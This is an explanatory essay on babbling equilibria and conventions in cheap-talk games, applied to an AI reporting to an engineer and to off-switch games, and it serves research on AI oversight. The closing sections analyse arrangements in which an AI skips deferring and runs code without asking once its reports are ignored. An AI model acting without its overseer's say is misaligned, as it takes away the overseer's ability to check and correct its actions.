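# Babbling equilibria and the problem of giving an AI's messages stable meaning

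## Senders, receivers and what a message can mean

In game theory, a babbling equilibrium is a situation in which a sender's messages are unrelated to what the sender knows, the receiver ignores them, and neither would do better by changing only its own behaviour. Economists and philosophers of language developed the idea with people in mind, but it also applies when a person oversees an AI system that knows more than they do.

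Suppose an AI system maintains a company's servers and proposes to install an update. The system can tell from the logs whether the update is safe, but the engineer who oversees it cannot. The system sends a short message, and the engineer either lets the update proceed or blocks it. (The off-switch game, a well-known model in AI safety, has much the same structure.) Suppose also, to make the problem as easy as possible, that installing safe updates and blocking unsafe ones is good for both. The engineer still has to know what the message means, which their shared aims do not determine.

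Game theorists call the AI in such cases the *sender* and the engineer the *receiver*. The sender knows the *state*, which is whatever fact matters to the decision. The receiver sees only the sender's *message* and then takes an *action*. Each party's *payoff* is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that party, and it depends on the state and the action. The sender's *strategy* is a rule that assigns a message to every state, and the receiver's strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every message, including messages that are never sent. A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The parties have a *common interest* if their payoffs are equal for every state and action.

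The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they bind nobody and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. They can still affect payoffs indirectly, because the receiver acts on them, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains. In the paper's example, a firm has one demanding job and one undemanding job, and an applicant called Sally knows her own ability. Both she and the firm do best when the job fits her, so she has no reason to lie and can simply tell the firm how able she is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information when interests agree only in part, though less precisely. Conflict of interest is the familiar reason for distrusting a message, but babbling can happen without it.

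### The lanterns of Old North Church

The standard model of cheap talk under common interest comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a work of philosophy. Lewis set out to defend the platitude that words mean what they do by convention and could have meant almost anything else. W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, and that nobody could have agreed on the first language without already having a language. Lewis replied with an account of conventions that need no agreement, and he used simple signals to show how it applies to meaning.

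Lewis's best-known example of a signal is the lanterns in the steeple of Old North Church in Boston. According to Old North Illuminated (2022), the sexton Robert Newman and the vestryman John Pulling held up two lanterns on the evening of 18 April 1775 to show that British troops were taking the route across the Charles River. Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's poem later changed the river to "sea" and put Paul Revere on the far shore, waiting for the light. The real Revere had arranged the signal before crossing over himself, as the history blog Boston 1775 explains in *How the Signal Lanterns Started to Glow in American Culture* (2018). Lewis follows the poem, with the sexton as the sender and Revere as the receiver.

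*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) specifies the full game. The troops stay home, set out by land or set out by sea, each with equal probability. The sexton can hang no lantern, one lantern or two. Revere can go home, warn the countryside of a land attack, or warn it of a sea attack. Each cell below lists the sexton's payoff first and Revere's second.

| State | Revere goes home | Revere warns "by land" | Revere warns "by sea" |
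|---|---|---|---|
| Troops stay home | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Troops set out by land | 0, 0 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Troops set out by sea | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

(Nothing hangs on the number 8; any positive number would do.)

Now suppose the sexton hangs no lantern if the troops stay home, one if they go by land and two if they go by sea, and Revere acts accordingly. Both get 8, the highest possible payoff, whatever the troops do. Neither can gain by changing his plan, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium. Lewis calls an equilibrium a *signalling system* when each state has its own message and the receiver always takes the right action.

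This code is one of six, because three messages can be paired with three states in six ways. Each pairing, together with the matching plan for Revere, gives a payoff of 8 every time. "Two if by land, and one if by sea" would have worked just as well. A *relabelling* changes one of these codes into another by swapping the messages in both men's plans at once, which leaves the payoffs unchanged.

The same game has much worse equilibria. In one, the sexton leaves the belfry dark whatever happens, and Revere goes home whatever he sees. Revere is right only when the troops stay home, so each man's average payoff is 8/3, or about 2.7. Neither can do better by changing only his own strategy, so this is also an equilibrium. It is a *pooling* equilibrium, meaning that the sender uses the same message in every state, and it is about the simplest kind of babbling equilibrium.

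Some equilibria fall in between. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern for an attack of either kind and none otherwise, while Revere takes any light to mean "by land". Their average payoff is 16/3, about 5.3. The sexton might like to report an attack by sea, but Revere's plan has no signal for it. This is called *partial pooling* because the messages distinguish some states and lump others together.

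### What makes a code a convention

Choosing a code is itself a game. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, simplify the story to two states, land and sea, and let each man pick one of two codes. Each gets 1 if both use "one if by land, two if by sea" or both use the reverse, and 0 if they pick different codes. Drivers choosing a side of the road face the same payoffs. Lewis called this a coordination problem, a situation in which interests mostly coincide and there are at least two equilibria from which anyone who departed alone would lose. Since neither code has a higher payoff, each man should use whichever one he thinks the other is more likely to be using, while the other reasons the same way about him.

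A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity that solves a problem of this kind when it keeps coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces his fuller definition. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone follows the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
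3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants it to be followed by all, so long as at most one person fails to follow it;
5. some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have had the same support if people had settled on it instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the group. The fifth clause reflects that conventions are arbitrary. In the lantern example, any of the other five codes could be the rival.

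Lewis's earlier, rougher definition of a convention also required that anyone who departs from it alone be worse off. A signalling system meets this requirement, but the dark belfry does not, because the sexton loses nothing by hanging a lantern that Revere will ignore. Babbling is therefore an equilibrium but not a convention in this sense, and a theory that predicted only equilibria would not rule it out.

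A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. The further levels matter in coordination because Revere's best plan depends on what he expects the sexton to do, which depends on what the sexton expects Revere to do. Lewis did not think that people work through these levels one by one, and he doubted that they often have expectations beyond about the fourth order. In his view, they need some public fact that justifies the lower-order expectations and would justify the higher-order ones if anybody asked.

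He named three sources of such expectations.

Agreement is the most effective way to establish a code. The sexton and Revere agree on the code beforehand, and each sees the other agree to it. They don't need to promise to follow it, because once each expects the other to follow it, doing so is in his own interest. But people must already share a language to agree on a code, which was Quine's complaint.

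Salience can help people coordinate without communicating. When the economist Thomas Schelling gave people coordination problems to solve this way, they often did much better than chance by picking whichever option stood out. The option had to be conspicuous in a way that each person expected the others to notice, but it did not have to be the best one. In the lantern game, salience helps only a little. A dark belfry is a fairly natural sign that nothing is happening, but nothing about a single lantern suggests land.

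Most everyday conventions rest on precedent. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and it became customary for the original caller to ring back. *Convention* also has a signalling case of this sort, which *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) takes up, in which a helper stands behind a truck and gestures to the driver, who is backing into a narrow space. The helper and driver rely on past experience of such gestures, not on any agreement.

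Lewis saw that precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose you rang me yesterday, the line went dead, and you rang back. Today I ring you and the line goes dead again. Doing the same as before could mean that you ring back, because you did yesterday, or that I do, because I was the one who called. Any past case resembles the present one in countless ways, and precedents guide people only because people mostly notice the same resemblances. Lewis could assume this of his neighbours in Oberlin, but whether an engineer and an AI system notice the same resemblances is an empirical question.

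Philosophers have since disputed nearly every clause of the definition. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might if it believed its language was the only possible one. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore criticized the common knowledge requirement. A recent restatement, *Convention for One Thought* (2026), describes Lewis's conventions as the equilibria of a simple matching game and treats common knowledge as one of several additions. The objections have some force against Lewis's account of the word "convention", but much less against his game, which needs only the payoffs and the strategies.

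### Literal meaning and equilibrium meaning

A message can have meaning in two senses. Its *literal meaning* is what it says in a language that exists before the game begins. An English sentence has this kind of meaning, while a lantern means nothing until somebody gives it a meaning. A message's *equilibrium meaning* comes from how the parties use it in a particular equilibrium.

A message's literal meaning can be completely different from what it conveys in equilibrium. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally can tell a firm "my ability is high" when it is high and "my ability is low" when it is low. She can also say "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" instead, or even say "low" when her ability is high and "high" when it is low. Each of these is an equilibrium if the firm interprets her messages using the same code, and in each she ends up in the right job.

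Blume (2022) states in *Meaning in Communication Games* that permuting the messages in any equilibrium of any such game produces an equivalent equilibrium, so anything that one message can mean, any other can mean too. In a talk on the same work, he adds that giving the parties a shared language removes no equilibria, since they can always ignore it. But he finds it implausible that people given arbitrary symbols would communicate successfully straight away, even with identical interests. Ludwig Wittgenstein had asked whether one could say "bububu" and mean that one will go for a walk if it doesn't rain, and answered that only in a language can anyone mean something by something. Blume agrees with Wittgenstein to the extent that he thinks equilibrium alone does not explain how a message gets its meaning, and that a pre-existing language has to be part of the explanation.

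Departing from literal meaning can help communication. In *Conversations*, Blume (2025) models two people who pool what they know, and compares strategies in which they infer as little as possible from what was said with strategies in which they infer more. When both know how many possibilities the other is still considering, the best strategies of the second kind do strictly better.

Equilibrium meaning has two parts. Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, call the set of states in which the sender sends a message its *indicative* meaning, and the action the message produces its *imperative* meaning. They take the distinction from Lewis, who observed that a signal in his simplest games works equally well as a signal *that* something is so and a signal *to* do something. In a signalling system, two lanterns indicate that the troops are coming by sea and produce a warning to that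 effect, and nothing in the game makes one of these the real meaning. Lepore and Stone think this shows how coarse Lewis's notion of meaning is. For the engineer, too, "The update is unsafe" and "block the update" have the same equilibrium meaning, though they differ in English, if the AI sends either one exactly when the update is unsafe and the engineer then blocks it.

Outside a signalling system, what a message indicates about the state may not match the action it produces. Under partial pooling, for example, a single lantern indicates an attack by land or by sea but produces a warning about land only. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes a game by Kevin Zollman in which one sender addresses two receivers who must do different things. If both receivers get the same message and respond to it differently, it identifies the state but not a single action. If each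 gets a separate message that specifies what to do, neither message alone reveals the state. An overseer who learns the state from an AI's message can still judge what to do, while one who learns only which action to take has in effect handed the decision to the AI.

Lewis's game leaves open whether the messages carry any information and which message stands for what. The dark belfry raises the first question and the six equally good codes raise the second, and answering one does not answer the other. Suppose Revere knows that the sexton is using one of the six codes but has no idea which. Whatever he sees in the belfry, all three states remain equally likely to him. He will be right a third of the time and his average payoff will be 8/3, the same as if the belfry were always dark.

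## Why ignoring every message is an equilibrium even when interests coincide

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and the dark belfry is one example. The same short proof applies whether the sender and the receiver want the same thing or opposite things.

### The proof

Before any message arrives, the receiver has a belief about how likely each state is, called the *prior*. The default is the action with the highest average payoff for the receiver under the prior, or any one of these actions if several tie. Suppose the receiver takes the default after every message, and the sender picks messages at random, regardless of the state.

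The choice of message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver takes the same action whatever the message, so in any given state every message gives the sender the same payoff. The sender may dislike that action in some states, but no message will change it. Choosing a message at random, regardless of the state, is therefore as good for the sender as any other strategy.

By Bayes' rule, the receiver's probability for a state after a message is the prior probability of the state, multiplied by the chance of that message in that state and divided by the overall chance of the message. Because the die roll doesn't depend on the state, these two chances are equal and cancel. The receiver is left with the prior, for which the default was already the best action.

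Ignoring every message is an equilibrium because neither party can gain by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin apply this argument to Sally, who is equally likely to have high or low ability. The firm gains 3 if it correctly places her in the undemanding job and 1 if it correctly places her in the demanding job, so a firm that ignores her messages always gives her the undemanding one. The firm then averages 1.5 and Sally 0.5. Both would do better if they communicated, with the firm averaging 2 and Sally 1.5, but neither can bring that about alone.

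Ignoring every message is always an equilibrium, provided the receiver has a best action to take when ignoring messages. Farrell and Rabin mention a 1992 example by Daniel Seidmann of a game that has no equilibrium of the usual kind without messages but has exactly one with them, and that one is informative. This cannot happen when there are finitely many states, messages and actions, as in all the games discussed here.

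*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes the receiver in a babbling equilibrium as simply playing a best response to the prior, so the loss from babbling depends on that prior. Suppose nine updates in ten are safe, and installing an unsafe update is as bad as rejecting a safe one. An engineer who ignores the AI and installs every update will be right 90% of the time. If only half the updates are safe, the engineer will be right 50% of the time.

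Common interest guarantees that a good equilibrium exists alongside the one in which every message is ignored. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that such games always have a fully revealing equilibrium, in which the receiver learns the state, provided there are enough messages. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves a related result, that when everyone gets the same payoff, the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff is always an equilibrium. If one party could gain by changing strategy alone, both would gain, and the original pair would not have been the best.

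Agents whose interests coincide can still settle on a bad equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. They get nothing if both choose 0, a prize if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium however large the prize is, because an agent that switches alone incurs the penalty. He concludes that when AI agents that learn by trial and error end up not using a message channel, their training may have converged to a bad equilibrium rather than failed to converge, and a wider channel would not help.

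### The two-state game in full

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) describes a game small enough to check by hand. It has two equally likely states, two messages and two actions, and both parties get 2 if the action fits the state and 0 otherwise. In terms of the server example, the AI sends "safe" or "unsafe" and the engineer installs or blocks the update. Each party has four strategies. Because their payoffs are equal, each cell shows one number, the average payoff over the two states.

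| AI's strategy | Engineer always installs | Engineer reads messages straight | Engineer reads messages in reverse | Engineer always blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends "safe" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports in reverse | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reports straight | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always sends "unsafe" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cell is an equilibrium if no number in its column is higher, so the AI cannot gain by switching, and no number in its row is higher, so the engineer cannot gain by switching either. Both cells with a 2 are equilibria, and so are the four corners, where the AI always sends the same message and the engineer always does the same thing.

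No other cell is an equilibrium. Suppose the AI always sends "safe" and the engineer takes messages at face value. The engineer can't gain by switching, but the AI could raise the payoff from 1 to 2 by reporting truthfully instead. For babbling to be an equilibrium, the engineer must therefore ignore even the message that the AI never sends.

There are also babbling equilibria in which the parties randomise. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to report straight or in reverse, and the engineer separately tosses a coin to decide how to read the report. The engineer could work out the state from either code if they knew which one the AI was using. Since they don't, they learn nothing from the message, which is equally likely in both states. The average payoff across the four middle cells is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. Any other strategy also averages 1 against a partner who tosses a coin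 in this way, so neither party can gain by switching.

### Outcomes and labels

These equilibria can differ in their labels and in their outcomes. An *outcome* specifies what the receiver does in each state and how often. The two cells with a 2 differ only in their labels, since in both the engineer installs every safe update and blocks every unsafe one. The corners have worse outcomes.

Gordon and colleagues illustrate differences of label with the word for a white house's colour, which is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. An observer can predict what speakers will do without knowing the word, as long as French and Polish speakers count the same houses as white. Farrell and Rabin call such differences "inessential". That is fair for two people who already share a code, but the label matters a great deal when someone from Paris and someone from Warsaw have just met.

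(Gordon and colleagues also list a third, harmless kind of multiplicity, which concerns responses to messages that nobody sends. If the sexton owned a third lantern and never hung all three, Revere could plan any response to three lanterns without changing what happens.)

*Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) lists every equilibrium of the game with three equally likely states. There are infinitely many, because the probabilities with which the parties randomise can vary continuously, but they produce only four success rates. Three of these are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which belong respectively to the signalling systems, partial pooling and babbling already described.

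The remaining equilibria succeed half the time. In the lantern game, the sexton could toss a coin between no lantern and one lantern if the troops stay home, between one and two if they go by land, and between none and two if they go by sea. Each signal then rules out exactly one state, and Revere tosses a coin between the other two. The sexton cannot do better by changing only his own strategy, because in every state Revere has an even chance of being right after either of the two signals the sexton uses, and would certainly be wrong after the third.

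### Why the standard refinements do not help

Many games have too many equilibria, so game theorists use *refinements*, extra conditions meant to discard the implausible ones. In signalling games, the best-known refinements concern messages that the sender never sends in equilibrium. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver should believe after a message with zero probability, so the receiver could believe almost anything. An equilibrium may hold only because the receiver would draw some odd conclusion from such a message.

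Michael Spence's model of education is the classic case. A degree costs able workers less than it costs others. There may be an equilibrium in which nobody studies, because employers would assume that a graduate was no abler than anyone else. But suppose that, for workers who are less able, a degree costs more than any rise in wages could repay. Employers should then conclude that any graduate is able, and the equilibrium breaks down. The *intuitive criterion* of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps generalizes this reasoning.

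The rule eliminates no equilibrium outcomes in cheap talk, because each one can also arise in an equilibrium that uses every message. If an equilibrium has an unused message, the sender can pick a message already in use and, whenever it would have been sent, toss a coin between the two. The receiver can respond to both in the same way. The two messages then carry the same information, so the same response is best for both, and the sender doesn't care which one to send. Repeating this for each unused message brings every message into use without changing the outcome, so a condition on beliefs after unused messages no longer applies.

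In the Boston example, the sexton rolls a die each evening to decide whether to hang no lantern, one or two, and Revere still goes home whatever he sees. The belfry is no longer always dark, but he learns nothing from the lanterns.

The construction works only if the choice of message doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. In Spence's model, a worker could not replace "no degree" with a coin toss between studying and not studying, because studying lowers the worker's payoff.

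Blume and colleagues use this argument against the intuitive criterion, and a similar one against two weaker conditions, perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) confirms that neither the intuitive criterion nor the stricter D1 criterion narrows down the equilibria of cheap-talk games. The paper proposes a different criterion, which favours the informative equilibrium in one example and babbling in another.

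Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a more demanding test called *strategic stability*. Roughly, each player has a small chance of choosing any available strategy by mistake. An equilibrium passes if, however these small mistakes are distributed, the altered game still has an equilibrium close to the original one. Babbling might seem likely to fail, since the sexton's mistakes could make a lantern slightly informative.

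Blume and colleagues point out that the lantern game has a babbling equilibrium that survives any small pattern of mistakes. The sexton has 27 possible plans, since he can choose any of three signals in each of three states, and Revere also has 27. Suppose each man picks one of his plans at random, with equal chances. If the sexton sometimes picks a plan by mistake, he can deliberately pick it slightly less often, so that the overall odds stay the same. Revere can do the same. The equilibrium therefore survives, even though its signals convey nothing. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) concludes that the whole family of refinements based on strategic stability has no power in cheap-talk games.

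A simpler idea is to discard any strategy that is *weakly dominated*, meaning another strategy does at least as well against everything the partner might do and better against something. In the table, reporting straight does not dominate always sending "safe", because it earns 2 if the engineer reads straight but 0 if the engineer reads in reverse, while always sending "safe" earns 1 in both cases. An informative message is worse than an empty one if the listener takes it to mean the opposite. Gordon and colleagues can rule out babbling by dominance only after they remove the reversed strategies, which amounts to giving the parties some language in advance.

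### Choosing the best equilibrium

One objection is that rational partners would not settle on ignoring messages, because both can see that a signalling system is best and would use one. Crawford and Sobel argued similarly for the most informative equilibrium in their own model, partly because it is efficient and partly because its efficiency makes it stand out. Chen and colleagues do not find efficiency a compelling reason in that model, where senders with different information disagree about which equilibrium is best. That disagreement disappears when interests coincide, because a signalling system gives both parties their highest payoff in every state, so the objection is most persuasive here.

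Even if both parties decide to use a signalling system, they still need to choose the same one. With n states and n messages, there are n messages to choose from for the first state, n − 1 for the second, and so on. That makes n! codes, which is 2 for two states, 6 for three and 120 for five. They all give the same payoff, so if nothing else distinguishes them, each party can only pick one at random.

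For n = 2, the AI and the engineer have an even chance of picking the same code. The engineer is right in both states if the codes match and in neither if they don't, so the average success rate is 1/2.

For n = 3, suppose the sexton happens to choose the familiar code, with one lantern for land and two for sea. Revere is equally likely to choose any of six readings.

| No lantern | One lantern | Two lanterns | States Revere gets right |
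|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Land | Sea | 3 |
| Home | Sea | Land | 1 |
| Land | Home | Sea | 1 |
| Sea | Land | Home | 1 |
| Land | Sea | Home | 0 |
| Sea | Home | Land | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6, so on average Revere gets one of the three states right. The sexton's other codes give the same result, because they only reorder the rows.

With n states, the receiver's randomly chosen code assigns the sender's message for any given state to that state with probability 1/n. The code is therefore correct for one state on average. If the states are equally likely, the parties succeed 1/n of the time, as they would by babbling.

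In the two-state game, suppose two partners each decide to use a signalling system and each toss a coin to choose which one. They are then playing the coin-tossing equilibrium described earlier, so they are babbling even though both followed the advice to choose the best equilibrium.

When some states are more likely than others, guessing what a message means is worse than ignoring it. With n states and a random code, the guess is still right 1/n of the time, because each state has the same 1/n chance of being read correctly. If nine in ten updates are safe, an engineer who guesses at the AI's code will be right half the time, while one who ignores the AI and installs every update will be right 90% of the time.

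Results also vary widely around the averages. With three states, one pair in six communicates perfectly and one in three gets every state wrong. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar failure in a game in which two agents must send the same symbol, either 0 or 1. One pair learns always to send 0 and another always to send 1, and both score perfectly. If the pairs then swap partners, everyone scores zero, even though each agent still follows the convention it learned.

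Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, calls this kind of predicament the "curse of symmetry". One way to escape it is to find a code that stands out. Lewis's example was planting a scarecrow up to its chest in quicksand to warn others. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, objects that this works only if a passer-by already sees the scarecrow as a sinking person, and so understands most of the message before any convention exists. This objection counts against salience as an explanation of how meaning began, but has less force against salience as a practical aid for people who already have a good deal in common.

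Farrell and Rabin reject babbling for a related reason. They concede that it might seem the most natural outcome to somebody who knew nothing about people, since no noise has an intrinsic link to any particular fact. But people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words and then consider whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Farrell and Rabin therefore call the babbling equilibrium in Sally's case absurd. They are surely right about Sally and the firm, but their argument relies on English, which is not part of the game. It applies to an engineer and an AI system only to the extent that they share a language.

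### What sets signalling systems apart

A signalling system differs from babbling in being a *strict* equilibrium, which means that anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. Lewis's rougher definition of a convention includes the same requirement. Huttegger states that, when there are as many messages as states, the signalling systems are exactly the strict equilibria.

A signalling system is a strict equilibrium because a change by either player alone leaves both worse off. If the sender changes the message for some state, the receiver mistakes that state for another and acts wrongly. If the receiver changes the response to some message, the action is wrong in the state where the sender uses that message.

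No other equilibrium is strict. If either party randomises, that party is indifferent between at least two options, which rules out strictness. If neither does, the sender must use the same message in at least two states, because a receiver who responded as well as possible would perfectly understand a sender with a separate message for every state. With equal numbers of messages and states, some message then goes unused, and the receiver can change the response to it without doing worse.

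Requiring equilibria to be strict would rule out babbling, but it would also rule out perfect communication in a language like English. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* notes that no strict equilibria exist when the numbers of states and messages differ. If there is a spare message, the receiver can change the response to it without loss, even when communication is perfect. English has many spare messages, since "the update is unsafe" and "don't install this" could serve equally well.

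Babbling is not a strict equilibrium, so a party can change strategy without doing worse. If the sexton, who has kept the belfry dark, starts hanging one lantern whenever the troops go by land, he loses nothing, and Revere gains by paying attention. In a population where such harmless changes accumulate, they can matter a great deal, and Huttegger proves that states without communication are unstable under natural selection. This process doesn't help two people reasoning through a single game, because the sexton does equally well either way and has no reason to start using the lantern.

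In a signalling system, by contrast, either party would lose by abandoning the shared code on its own, whichever code they use. If an AI and an engineer have settled on "safe" as the signal for a dangerous update, either would lose by switching to plain English while the other kept to the code.

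## What a missing or mistaken code costs in a shutdown game

The AI that looks after the servers has to wait for the engineer's decision. If it could also install updates without asking, the lack of a shared code would leave the engineer uninformed and could remove the AI's reason to ask.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of when an AI should ask. A robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once without giving the human a say (for instance, by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both parties receive the action's value to the human if the action goes ahead, and 0 otherwise. The human knows this value, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

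Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. The robot gets an average of 1 by acting at once and 0 by switching itself off. If it defers, the human allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it is worth −2, for an average of 2. With a rational human, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. The incentive to defer can disappear if the human makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

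The human in this game knows everything the robot knows, so the robot has nothing to report. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each make a private observation, which may reveal only part of the state. Their moves are unchanged, and they still receive identical payoffs. If the AI's observation adds nothing to the human's, the AI can always defer without loss. If the human's adds nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to defer. The interesting cases are those in which each observes something the other doesn't.

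The paper also adds cheap talk, in which the human and the AI each send one message after making their observations and before acting. A larger set of messages never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve, because they can leave the extra messages unused. If the AI has at least as many messages as there are observations it could make, it can report exactly what it saw, and one of the best arrangements is for it to do so and then always defer to the human.

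These theorems are about *optimal policy pairs*, the pairs of strategies with the highest average payoff. They rank sets of messages only by size. That is enough if the parties have already agreed what each message means, because an optimal pair includes a code that both follow. But relabelling the messages turns any such pair into another equally good one, and the theorems don't determine which one the parties should use. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on the framework behind these games, describes the optimal pair as the best that human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and adds that a real system must also cope with coordination problems.

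### The File Deletion Game

An example from Garber and colleagues shows what the code is worth. A user wants an AI to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only the user knows. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. *Legacy* code works on 1.0 and *modern* code on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both parties:

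| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The AI can run the code, shut down, or defer to the user. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

Let the AI also send one of two messages, "legacy" or "modern". The next table shows the payoff in each state under four arrangements.

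| Arrangement | 1.0, legacy | 1.0, modern | 2.0, legacy | 2.0, modern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code, AI always defers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Messages ignored, AI runs legacy code unasked | 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 7/4 |
| Messages ignored, AI always defers | 0 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Opposite codes, AI always defers | 0 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −3/2 |

With a shared code, the user runs the program exactly when the program suits the system. No arrangement can do better, because this one earns both positive payoffs and avoids both negative ones.

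If the user ignores the messages and the AI always defers, the user has to decide from the version number alone. With version 1.0, running the program yields (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user stops it. With version 2.0, it yields (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the user lets it run.

Deferring works poorly with legacy code, because the user stops it on the system where it would work and allows it on the one where it fails, for an average of −1/2. Running legacy code without asking averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The AI should still defer with modern code, because the user will stop it on version 1.0 and prevent a crash. Running legacy code and deferring with modern code averages 7/4 overall. Without messages, the AI has nine possible plans, since it can run, defer or shut down with each type of code, and none of the others averages more than 5/4.

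In the last row of the table, the user takes "legacy" to mean modern and "modern" to mean legacy. The user therefore runs modern code on version 1.0 and legacy code on version 2.0, and stops the program in the two states where it would have worked. The average payoff is −3/2, which is worse than never switching the AI on. This happens even though the AI reports accurately by its own code, defers every time, and has the same preferences as the user.

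### How sure the user has to be

Let p be the chance that the AI and the user have the same code, and 1 − p the chance that their codes are opposite. If the AI always defers and the user acts on its reports, the average payoff is

2p − (3/2)(1 − p) = (7p − 3)/2.

The expected payoff from following the messages is higher than 7/4 only if p, the probability that the codes match, exceeds 13/14, or about 93%. Compared with ignoring the messages, following them gains 2 − 7/4 = 1/4 if the codes match and loses 7/4 + 3/2 = 13/4 if they are opposite. The possible loss is thirteen times the possible gain, so the odds that the codes match must be better than thirteen to one.

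At p = 0.9, for instance, acting on the reports gives an average payoff of 1.65. The pair would do better if the user ignored the reports, and the AI knew this and ran legacy code without asking. An overseer who is fairly confident of understanding an AI can therefore be right to ignore its reports, and the AI then has no reason to defer when it has legacy code.

The user and the AI could still get stuck with the worse arrangement. Suppose the AI always defers, and a user with version 2.0 receives the message "legacy". Running the program loses 1 if the codes match and gains 5 if they are opposite, so the user should stop it if p is above 5/6. The other combinations of version and message have lower thresholds. An AI with legacy code should defer to a user who acts on its reports if p is above 3/4. When p is between 5/6 and 13/14, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, even though both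 would gain if they stopped using the messages.

The figure of 13/14 depends on the payoffs. Legacy code does little damage on version 2.0, so running it unasked loses little compared with communicating. If that mistake caused a loss of 3 instead of 1, the best average without messages would fall to 5/4 and the average with opposite codes to −2. Acting on the reports would then be worthwhile if p exceeded 13/16, or about 81%.

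In the earlier server example, an engineer who ignored the AI lost only the information in its messages. In the File Deletion Game, ignoring the messages also changes how often the AI asks. The AI runs legacy code at once for the user's benefit, because doing so raises their shared payoff. But Garber and colleagues point out that this kind of payoff may not include everything the human cares about. An overseer who values being asked for its own sake, or who doubts that the AI's goals are right, loses something that the 7/4 payoff doesn't include.

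### When actions stand in for messages

Even if the messages mean nothing, the AI's choice to defer can be informative. An AI that follows the 7/4 plan defers only when it has modern code, so a user who knows the plan can infer from a deferral that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication.

In the File Deletion Game, this inference happens not to affect what the user does. A user with version 1.0 would stop the program anyway, and a user with version 2.0 would let it run. The 7/4 plan therefore works even if the user draws no conclusion from being asked.

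In a variant of the game, the AI should defer less often when the user knows more. The system has three equally likely versions, and the code has two equally likely types. Type A earns 1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and 3 on 2.0, while type B earns −5, 3 and 3. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always defer and the user should allow the program only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the AI should run type A without asking and defer only with type B, which the user should allow on 1.1 and 2.0. This raises the average to 4/3. Deferring can be interpreted as a signal for type B, but signalling can't be the whole explanation, because the plans remain optimal even if the user ignores the AI's choice to defer.

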